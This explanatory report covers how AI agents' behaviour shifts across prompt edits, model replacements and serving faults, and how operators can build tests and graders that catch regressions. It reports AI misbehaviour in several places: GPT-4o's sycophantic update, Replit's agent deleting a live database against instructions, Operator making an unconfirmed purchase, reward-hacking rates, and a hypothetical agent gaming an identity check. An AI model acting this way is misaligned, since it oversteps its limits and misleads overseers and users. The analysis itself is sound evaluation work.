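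### What changes inside the requests, and who records why

The operator of a vendor's agent often can't see which instructions an update has changed. To capture the instructions, Paixão and colleagues ran almost every stable release of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode in a fresh environment, gave each the same short prompt, and intercepted its first request to the main model. This worked for 1,886 of 1,911 releases.

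Tool definitions made up 77% of the latest request in Claude Code, 72% in Qwen Code, 63% in OpenCode, 41% in Codex and 19% in Gemini CLI. Claude Code's system prompt accounted for only 13% of its request, and the description of one tool, used to coordinate several agents, was longer than all of Claude Code's other instruction text combined. Comparing only the system prompts of two releases would miss most of what the model reads.

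Outside the tool definitions, most of the text is instructions on how the model should behave. In a typical release, about three-quarters of it covers how to communicate, how to write code and when to use tools. Rules on permissions and risky operations take up 2% to 6%.

Only 29% of releases changed an instruction or a tool definition, and the typical change affected between 0.6% and 2% of the request. Five to ten releases accounted for half of all the edited text in each agent. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for looking up other tools, which cut the request to about a quarter of its previous length. The next release, a day later, restored the 18 definitions. Claude Code's policy on adding comments to code changed five times, from a near-total ban to an instruction to match the existing code.

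These figures describe only the text; Paixão and colleagues did not test its effects. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its consequences. The wording of the length limits that Anthropic withdrew in April was about 130 characters long, less than 0.2% of a request as long as Claude Code's latest.

The researchers then looked at why developers made the changes in the four agents whose development history is public. They examined 496 sets of changes, most of them pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers discuss before accepting. A language model classified the reasons, and its classifications agreed closely with those of human reviewers on a sample. Developers explained why they had changed the instructions or tool definitions in 48% of cases. In another 42% they explained only the accompanying code, such as a new feature, and in 10% they gave no reason.

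Developers were most forthcoming about their reasons when they wanted to correct the model's behaviour. They cited safety in only 13 cases, and for only two of the 24 explained changes to rules on permissions and hard-to-reverse operations. Some may have had safety in mind without writing it down.

Documentation may be worse in ordinary software projects. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour et al., 2025), cited by Paixão and colleagues, found that only 21.9% of the commits that changed a prompt mentioned the change. A commit is a saved set of edits with a short message attached, and that message is often the only record of why a line exists.

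If nobody records why a line was added to a prompt, the line is hard to edit or test later. Suppose the refund shop's prompt contains the sentence "do not mention the order total before the customer does", and nobody remembers who added it. It might be a workaround for a model the shop no longer uses, or it might stop the agent from revealing details to a caller who has not yet proved their identity. If the shop deletes the sentence, a test suite can show that refunds still go through, but nobody will think to test for a leak unless they know what the sentence was for.

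## What happens when the model is replaced or updated?

Even if the refund shop leaves its prompt, tools and scaffold alone, the model will eventually change. The shop may choose a newer model because it is cheaper or more capable. The provider may retire the old model, which forces the shop to move. The provider may also change how its servers run the model without announcing it, so that the model behaves differently under the same name.

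How much the shop can test depends on the kind of change. Before a voluntary move, it can compare the two models for as long as it likes and keep the old one if the new one does worse. If the old model is being retired, the shop has to switch by a deadline. If the change is unannounced, the shop doesn't know to test for it, and by the time somebody notices a problem, the earlier behaviour may no longer be available for comparison.

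### How long an operator can keep a model

An operator selects a model by name. Some names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refer to a fixed version, or snapshot. Others are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a different model. Google offers aliases that switch automatically to the latest stable model, and OpenAI routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family. An operator who uses a self-updating alias loses the chance to test the new model before the switch.

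Staying on a fixed model version only postpones the switch to a newer one, because providers eventually turn old versions off. The table compares the rules, as of June 2026, in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's equivalent list, and Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on November 23, 2026, retirement on January 22, 2027 |
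| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on June 11, 2026, shutdown on December 11, 2026 |
| Google | Advance notice, with no stated minimum | Gemini 2.5 Pro: shutdown no earlier than October 16, 2026 |

OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, although neither looks like a specialised variant, and OpenAI doesn't explain why in its list. Anthropic's dates apply only to platforms it operates. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service have their own schedules, so two customers of the same model can face different deadlines.

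Six Claude models from 2025 have been retired or have a retirement date. Each lasts 12 to 15 months, counting from the date in its name. An operator of a Claude agent can therefore expect to replace the model and retest the agent about once a year.

Waiting until the deadline makes the change larger. Anthropic recommends replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5, skipping Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Moving early is also risky, because the recommendation can change. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5. By November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, so a team that had started promptly might have spent its time testing a model that OpenAI no longer recommended.

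In June 2026, Google's recommended replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was still a preview version. The preview of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had lasted less than four months, so a team that followed the recommendation could have been forced to migrate again soon afterwards.

Providers can also withdraw testing tools. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers built and ran their evaluation suites, to shut down on November 30, 2026, less than two weeks before GPT-5. An operator can avoid these deadlines by hosting a model with downloadable weights, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues did to compare Qwen Code releases, but then has to run the servers.

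### Why a prompt tuned to one model misfires on the next

After months of revision, a prompt is partly a list of corrections for one model's habits. If the shop's old model often skipped the identity check, somebody may have written "CRITICAL: You MUST call verify_identity". That emphasis may have been right for the old model, but a model that responds more strongly to it might demand proof of identity from a customer who only wants to know the delivery charge.

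Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. Wording that operators added to make earlier models use their tools more can therefore make these models overuse them. The guide recommends replacing capitals and "MUST" with ordinary wording such as "Use this tool when...".

An instruction can also help one model and harm the next one from the same company. Claude Opus 5 writes longer responses than its predecessors, so Anthropic suggests asking it to be concise. Claude Fable 5.1 tends to write too few progress updates between tool calls, so Anthropic advises removing any instruction to keep those updates brief. An operator who kept the same prompt when moving from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 would be correcting a fault that the new model doesn't have.

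According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra, part of the company's newest model family, is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. It is also more sensitive to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, and a vague or conflicting line in one of them can make it stop early. Asking for clarification may be better when a refund agent is talking to a customer. But if the same agent processes a queue of claims overnight, nobody is there to answer, and the claims are still unprocessed in the morning.

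Some old instructions trigger refusals after a model update. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* cautions against telling the model to write out its internal reasoning in its response, because a safety filter may decline the request. If the operator has set up a fallback, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A shop whose prompt says "explain your reasoning before each refund" could therefore end up with two different models handling its customers.

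Companies disagree about how much of the old prompt to keep, and OpenAI's own guides differ. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that older prompts often spell out too much of the process, which can add noise or make answers mechanical. OpenAI's general guide to the same model, quoted by Willison (2026), tells developers to treat it as "not a drop-in replacement" and start with a fresh, minimal prompt. But OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5*, written for coding agents that carry out the migration, is more conservative about workflows with certain risks, such as a strict output format without a schema. For these, it recommends changing the model's name, keeping the reasoning effort the same, and making only the smallest prompt edits that the workflow needs.

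If the shop changes the model and rewrites the prompt on the same day, it can't tell which caused a drop in identity checks. It could instead run the old prompt on the new model, record what changed, and then rewrite the prompt. This requires an extra round of testing, which is harder to fit into 60 days' notice than six months'.

Rewriting the prompt may well be worthwhile. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that cutting Claude Code's system prompt by 80% caused no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. The result is encouraging, but the length limits of April 2026 had also passed Anthropic's initial evaluations.

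Replacing or updating a model can change which settings work, as well as how the model behaves. Anthropic removed the temperature setting and two related ones from the October 2026 version of its interface, and a request that includes them now returns an error. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for the same settings, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The error is more helpful because it stops the program and somebody has to look. An operator who had set a low temperature to keep an agent consistent could move to Gemini 3.6 Flash without learning that the setting no longer had any effect.

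Labels such as "upgrade" give little guidance about behaviour. Anthropic calls Opus 5 "a drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8, which is fair for its price and most of its features, but Anthropic's prompting guide lists differences in response length, task scope, delegation and how much the model checks its work. Google says most applications need few changes, but the necessary ones are hard to predict without testing the prompts on the new version.

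### Changed behaviour and lost capability

The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent.

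Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. The test of identifying primes had used only prime numbers. When they added composite numbers, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither could tell primes from composites. In the coding test, the June version's programs had failed because it put formatting marks around its code, and the test tried to run those marks as part of the program.

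The reply is convincing about the programs but less clear-cut about the prime numbers. Chen and colleagues repeated that test with equal numbers of primes and composites and still reported a fall from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, which is close to the June result but far from the March one.

The distinction between changed behaviour and lost ability matters less to an operator than to a researcher. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a change in behaviour can be as disruptive to users as a loss of ability. If a shop's software expects bare code from the agent, formatting marks break the software even when the code inside them is good. The distinction does help the shop choose a repair. If only the model's behaviour has changed, the shop can strip the marks or adjust the prompt, but a lost ability may require a different model.

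The study that found the fall from 52% to 10% compared two dated snapshots, although *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the fall as an example of a change without a new version. A developer who used the alias "gpt-4" would have seen the change when OpenAI redirected the alias from one snapshot to the next. A developer who had asked for the March snapshot by name would have kept the old behaviour until OpenAI retired it.

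### Negative flips

A new model can match or beat the old one's overall score and still fail tasks that the old one handled. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called these cases negative flips. They studied image classifiers, where an update can mislabel pictures that the previous version labelled correctly. Tasks that change from failure to success are positive flips.

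If a is the old model's score and b is the new one's, then:

b − a = (share of positive flips) − (share of negative flips)

The overall score shows only the net effect of changing the model, so 20 new failures and 20 new successes on 500 tasks leave it unchanged. For a shop's customer service agent, the change would still be harmful overall if the new failures were all refunds without an identity check and the new successes were better-worded apologies.

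A new model can score higher overall and still fail many tasks that the old model passed. The share of these failures, called negative flips, can be as high as the old model's score or the new model's failure rate, whichever is smaller. If the old model scored 80% and the new one scores 84%, up to 16% of the tasks could be negative flips, or 80 out of 500. The true number is usually lower because two models tend to succeed on the same tasks, but it can't be calculated from the overall scores alone. Reporting results by slice, or group of related tasks, can expose a cluster of new failures.

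Some flips are random. When Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran the same release of Qwen Code twice, the outcomes disagreed in 12.3% of cases. At that rate, an unchanged agent would produce about 31 negative and 31 positive flips on 500 tasks. So 20 flips in each direction, from a single run of each model, might be due to chance. Before blaming the new model, the shop needs to run the old one twice and count the flips.

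Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. They found that updates made some previously correct answers wrong (negative flips) even when average performance improved. Their training method reduced negative flips by up to 40% in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two older open models. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an operator who uses a model through an API can count negative flips but can't use the method to reduce them.

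*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in code written by older OpenAI models. GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo at including the imports and declarations a program needs. GPT-4o mini's code ran up to 80% slower than GPT-4o's. Readability and ease of maintenance held up better, so a reviewer who only skimmed the code might have missed both problems.

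No one seems to have published a count of negative flips between the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent evidence is about how the models work rather than which tasks they fail.

### Same score, different way of working

In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs by coding agents built on 117 models. They wrote a program that sorts each tool call into a category, such as searching, reading, editing or testing, so they could compare agents whose tools have different names.

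They then found 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold but different models and scored within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. In every pair, the two agents differed by more than sampling error on at least two of six measures of workflow, such as the number of tool calls or the share of those calls spent exploring. In 58 pairs, they differed on at least three.

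As a control, the researchers split the repeated runs of a single agent into two halves and compared them. The halves differed on two or more measures in only 6.4% of cases, and on three or more in 0.8%, so random variation explains very little of the difference between models. However, the paired models can come from different companies, so the results show how much an agent may change when an operator switches models, not how much each new release differs from the last.

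The paper compares successive releases of GPT and Claude Opus models on 110 recent tasks in a generic scaffold, with five runs per task. The GPT models in the table used medium reasoning effort, and the Claude models used high effort.

| Model | Tool calls per run | Edits made with a Python script | Reads of a selected line range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2 | 69.0% | 87.4% |
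| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 0.3% | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8 | 4.6% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.2 | 4.3% | 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 | 7.7% | 57.7% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 made almost the same number of tool calls, and GPT-5.6 Sol made about half as many. One call can combine several operations, so the number of calls doesn't measure how much work a model did. For the Claude models, the number of calls fell over three releases and then returned to its starting level.

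Anthropic calls Opus 5 a drop-in upgrade for Opus 4.8, but it made 43% more calls. If an operator had set a limit of 45 steps after watching Opus 4.8, that model would have had room to spare, but the average Opus 5 run would exceed the limit. The operator might then see the success rate fall and conclude that the new model was worse at the job.

The way a model edits files can matter as much as the number of steps. In Codex, GPT-5.5 made only 31% of its edits with the built-in editing tool and 55% through Python scripts. If a company required human approval only when the model used the editing tool, most of these edits would bypass approval.

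Changing the reasoning effort can affect an agent's behaviour more than changing the model. Raising GPT-5.5 from medium to extra-high effort increased its tool calls from 24.2 to 43.4. OpenAI advises developers migrating to GPT-6 to keep their current effort level where the new model supports it. This keeps the setting constant, but "medium" may not mean the same amount of work on both models.

These habits are stable enough to identify an agent. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised how 16 agents behaved on tasks in some programming languages, then tried to recognise each agent from its behaviour on tasks in other languages. The closest match was the right agent 90.3% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. The categories are less certain, because the sorting program's labels for the type of operation matched those of a panel of six language models in only 82.4% of the sampled calls, though this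 doesn't affect the count of tool calls.

### Format failures across Claude models

Chishti and colleagues tested a simpler behaviour, whether a model returns its answer in the form the prompt requires. They wrote 25 prompts for login functions, data validation and structured output such as JSON. They ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models, from Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and checked the responses against requirements such as "code only, no explanation".

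The functions for logins and databases stayed fairly stable, while the JSON tasks varied a good deal:

- Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata.
- Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python.
- When data was missing, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result and cited security concerns.
- Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of error that a function raised, which could break any program that was waiting for the original type.

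The empty result may be the better response to missing data, and a human reader might prefer it, but a program that expects a filled-in record would still fail on it.

The trial shows that such failures occur but not how often. The researchers worked by hand in Anthropic's web interface, which doesn't let users lock the model version or control the settings, and they did not report failure rates for each model. They also compared small models with large ones, not only old with new, so some of the differences come from the choice of product rather than an update.

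### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

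The update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared tasks before release. It had also done well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of everyone else. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it decided to launch based on the positive results.

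A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People often like being agreed with, at least in the short run, so a test that measures whether users like the responses can reward the fault it should catch. The testers' unease was better evidence, but they had no numbers to set against the quantified results.

The cause resembles the way prompt edits interact. OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is not quantitative.

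### Three serving faults at Anthropic

A model's behaviour can also deteriorate without retraining. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how three faults in the company's servers affected Claude models in August and September 2025, although the models' names and weights had not changed.

The earliest began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same kind of server as the first, so some users had a consistently worse agent while most noticed nothing.

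On August 25, a faulty server configuration began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users writing in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a response, and others got code with obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on September 2.

The remaining fault also dates from August 25, when Anthropic deployed new code for selecting the next token. This exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates code for the company's chips. Different parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable, so the server sometimes discarded the most probable token. The symptoms depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

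Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a task could still succeed after a bad token or two. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, much as the changes to Claude Code did the following spring. Anthropic has since added more sensitive evaluations and runs them continuously on the servers that customers use.

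Requesting a fixed version would not have protected an operator from any of this, because the version never changed. Such faults are also hard to recognise from outside. Chishti and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 to write a database function on two consecutive days. Its code passed all their tests on the first day but failed a test of safe text encoding on the second, while Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days. They took this as a sign of a silent change in Anthropic's servers, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation explains the result equally well.

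## How can a test tell whether an agent still does what its operator wants?

To notice changes like these, an operator needs a test that can distinguish acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. Engineers call the source of a test's expected answer its oracle. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that machine-learning systems often lack a clear oracle.

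An agent can often complete the same task in several acceptable ways. The shop's refund agent may look up the order before or after it verifies the customer, and it may ask for an email address or a postcode. The task also leaves out much of what the operator wants. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically written tests, gives the example of a refund, where the agent should get the customer's confirmation beforehand and report back afterwards. Those duties come from company policy, not from the customer's request.

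Operators want some things that no policy states. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks in which an agent can do what the user asked and still do something nobody authorised. In one, the user wants a review meeting moved to 11 o'clock, and the guests include external partners. An agent that also sends the partners unsolicited invitations has overstepped, though few operators would have thought to forbid it. Another 45 of the tasks are ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two messages match the description. The agent should ask which one the user means.

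### One refund, four graders

Suppose the shop has one recorded run it considers correct, in which the agent looks up the order, verifies the customer and then issues the refund. The table compares four ways to grade new runs. The order rule requires a successful call to verify_identity at some point before process_refund.

| What the agent does | Final database | Exact steps | Order rule | Model as judge |
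|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order, verifies, refunds | Pass | Pass | Pass | Should pass |
| Verifies, looks up the order, refunds | Pass | Fail | Pass | Should pass |
| Looks up the order, refunds, verifies | Pass | Fail | Fail | Should fail |
| Looks up the order, verifies with details copied from it, refunds | Pass | Pass | Pass | Should fail |

All four runs pass the database check because the right amount reaches the right card every time. Even if the database also logged identity checks, the grader would need to compare timestamps to catch the agent that paid first and verified later, since the final state would contain both records.

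A test that requires an exact sequence of actions rejects the agent that verified before it looked up the order, even though that agent did nothing wrong. Anthropic considers such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton paper, reports that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the sequence, so exact matching would raise many false alarms.

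The order rule fixes this by constraining only the two steps whose order matters. But the agent that copied the customer's details from the order record into verify_identity still passes, even though copying them doesn't confirm that the person in the chat is the customer. A programmer who foresaw this could write a check for it. A language model that reads the whole run might detect this without a specific rule.

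Reading the conversation can also mislead a grader. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run by a banking agent and deleted only the call that logs the identity check, along with its result. A test program written by a coding agent still passed the run, because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation. The official check failed it, because the database contained no record of verification. The right verdict depends on whether the bank wants its agent only to identify customers or also to record that it did so.

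In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how much an outcome check can miss. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent in each run had broken policy, misstated it, invented data, claimed actions it had not taken, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered.

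| Model | Retail success | Retail success without violations | Airline success | Airline success without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation. If a retailer had replaced Kimi with Mistral, its success rate would have risen by seven percentage points while its share of clean runs fell by eleven. The share of clean runs is the stricter measure, but it weights all violations equally, so a slightly misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden refund.

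### How reliable is a model judge?

When Cao and colleagues checked their judge by hand, people confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen assessments, and about 94% to 95% of the 131 successful airline runs that the judge had marked as containing violations. Some of the judge's mistakes were about wording, such as treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. These checks mostly concern violations that the judge reported, so they don't show how many it missed. GPT-5 was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, and a model may rate its own output too favourably.

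High agreement can be misleading when nearly every run is good. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates this with two graders who both pass 85 of 100 runs, both fail five and disagree on ten. They agree on 90% of runs. But each passes 90% overall, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

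If a judge and a human reviewer agree on 90% of runs but would agree on 82% by chance, their chance-corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Raw agreement can be even more misleading when bad runs are rare. If 2% of a shop's refund runs are bad, a judge that passes every run will agree with a human reviewer 98% of the time and never detect a regression.

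Judges can also be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues tested the model judge from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, on 500 tasks:

- When it graded the same input twice at temperature zero, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks.
- It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. However, it also failed to give full marks to the reference answer itself on 25, so the rewording may explain only some of these rejections.
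- Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off. It failed values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40.

A line of code would apply the 5% rule without error. Anthropic therefore recommends code graders wherever possible and model judges where the task needs them. It also suggests giving the judge a clear rubric, grading each criterion separately, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information.

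A judge has a prompt and a model version of its own, so it can drift for the same reasons as an agent. Let p be the true share of acceptable runs, s the share of acceptable runs that the judge passes, and f the share of unacceptable runs that it passes. The pass rate that the operator sees is:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 98% of the shop's runs are acceptable, and the judge passes 97% of acceptable runs and 30% of unacceptable ones. The measured pass rate is then 95.7%. If the provider retires the judge's model and the replacement passes 93% of acceptable runs and the same 30% of unacceptable ones, the measured rate drops to 91.7%, although the agent has not changed.

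An imperfect judge also makes real regressions look smaller. If s and f stay fixed, the change in q equals the change in p multiplied by s − f, which is 0.67 in this example. If the true rate fell from 98% to 94%, the shop would see a fall of only 2.7 points. The shop can separate drift in the judge from a change in the agent by having the old and new judges grade the same stored runs before the old judge's model becomes unavailable.

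### When the test is wrong

τ-bench compares the final database with an answer key, so a faulty key produces a wrong verdict every time. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When the Princeton researchers dropped those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly. Their confidence also matched their results better, because a faulty key had made agents look overconfident when they were right.

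Errors like these can look like a regression when a better agent gives an answer the test doesn't expect. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The research organisation METR had tasks that told agents to reach a certain score but passed them only if they exceeded it, which penalised models for following the instructions. An operator using such a test could see scores fall after switching to a model that follows instructions more closely.

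The grader's strictness can affect a score more than the choice of model. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive scaffold.

Graders can also hide regressions by passing faulty runs. Zhang and colleagues tested the official graders of 146 τ²-bench tasks with runs they had constructed to be right or wrong. For 89 tasks, the grader judged every run correctly. For another 33, it passed at least one run with a missing step or a slightly wrong argument, and on average it caught only 53% of such runs.

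For the remaining 24, all of them airline tasks, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check. On 23 of these, doing nothing earns full marks, so an agent that stopped acting after a prompt edit would still score perfectly on them. (Cuadron and colleagues also counted 24 faulty tasks, but in the original benchmark and for different reasons.)

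Expert review reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them, yet a later audit found that 26 of the 500 tasks in the final set still accepted wrong fixes. Manual review found that 101 of the 580 tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer customer-service benchmark, needed correction. An operator's private test suite has probably had far less scrutiny.

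Official graders more often err by being too lenient, but an operator who asks a coding agent to write the tests should expect them to be too strict. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, the tests generated by Zhang and colleagues' own system accepted only 45% of the official solutions.

Reading the transcripts is the most direct way to tell whether the agent or the test is to blame for a failed run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sets out a procedure in which a human or model checks whether the agent clearly broke a written policy, and then whether it reasonably followed the user's instructions. If the agent passes both checks, the test is suspect.

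Transcripts are worth reading even when scores improve. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, measured a nine-point gain for a new model on data-analysis tasks. The gain came into doubt when he found in the transcripts that the model had developed a habit of adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns.

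### Simulated customers

A customer's next message depends on the agent's last one, so a test of a conversation can't just replay a recorded customer. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, working from a brief that the agent never sees.

The briefs can be precise. In one τ²-bench task that Zhang and colleagues describe, the customer wants to remove a passenger from an existing booking and book a round trip from New York to the West Coast. She wants the cheapest non-stop flights in basic economy, without insurance. She also wants to pay with her smaller gift card first and get every free bag she is entitled to. These precise preferences give the task one correct outcome, which makes it easy to grade. Real customers are often vaguer, and some don't know what they want until the agent offers it.

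Simulators also make mistakes that a person would not. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry it out. As a result, some runs passed by accident. Suppose the shop's policy rules out a refund, but the agent offers one anyway. If the conversation ends before the agent can pay, the database is unchanged and the run passes.

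The customer's style also matters, as the Princeton tests with casual phrasing showed. *τ-Emotion-Bench* gives its customers emotions in ten settings, from airlines to schools. A person using the same tools completed selected tasks that the models had failed on every attempt, so those tasks were possible.

A simulated customer's behaviour can also change when the model behind it changes. Cao and colleagues simulated customers with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI is retiring. A shop that built its tests on GPT-4.1 will have to switch to another model, and its old and new scores will no longer be strictly comparable.

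### What test conditions leave out

Anthropic advises teams to start every test run in a clean environment, because leftovers from earlier runs can distort the results. In some of its own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of previous attempts. But a suite made up entirely of short, fresh sessions cannot reveal faults that appear only in long or interrupted ones, such as the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity. Tests of an internal build can also miss faults, because customers may be running different code.

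Tests also go out of date. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, an old test that expects the agent to refuse a refund on day 45 will fail an agent that correctly grants it. An outdated test is harder to notice when it still passes, as tests about a discontinued product can for months while customers ask about its replacement. The Princeton researchers criticise benchmarks for freezing their databases and interfaces when real ones keep changing, and recommend generating varied tasks and repeating the tests over time.

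Testing for situations that nobody foresaw is harder still. The Princeton researchers discuss two incidents from 2025 in which agents that had seemed capable acted unexpectedly. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs for delivery, bought some for $31.43 without asking the user to confirm.

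The researchers argue that systematic testing with their measures could have found both weaknesses before release. That is easier to say in hindsight, because a test for unconfirmed purchases would have caught the problem only if it included a user who asked the agent to look for something but not to buy it.

### Passing by a shortcut

An agent may also satisfy a grader without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results for this behaviour in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

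With only 25 scenarios, a rate near 4% could mean occasional cheating in all of them or constant cheating in one. The scenarios also test for cheating specifically, so an agent at an ordinary refund desk should cheat less often. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to dismiss, so a shop could greatly increase its agent's tendency to cheat by changing models.

A regression suite might not show that an agent has stopped doing what its operator wants, or might show the change as an improvement. Suppose the grader requires a call to verify_identity, and the new model learns that the call always succeeds if it copies the customer's details from the order record instead of asking for them. The pass rate could rise because the agent no longer loses customers who can't remember which email address they used. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) similarly gives agents multi-step tasks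 in which they could skip a verification step.

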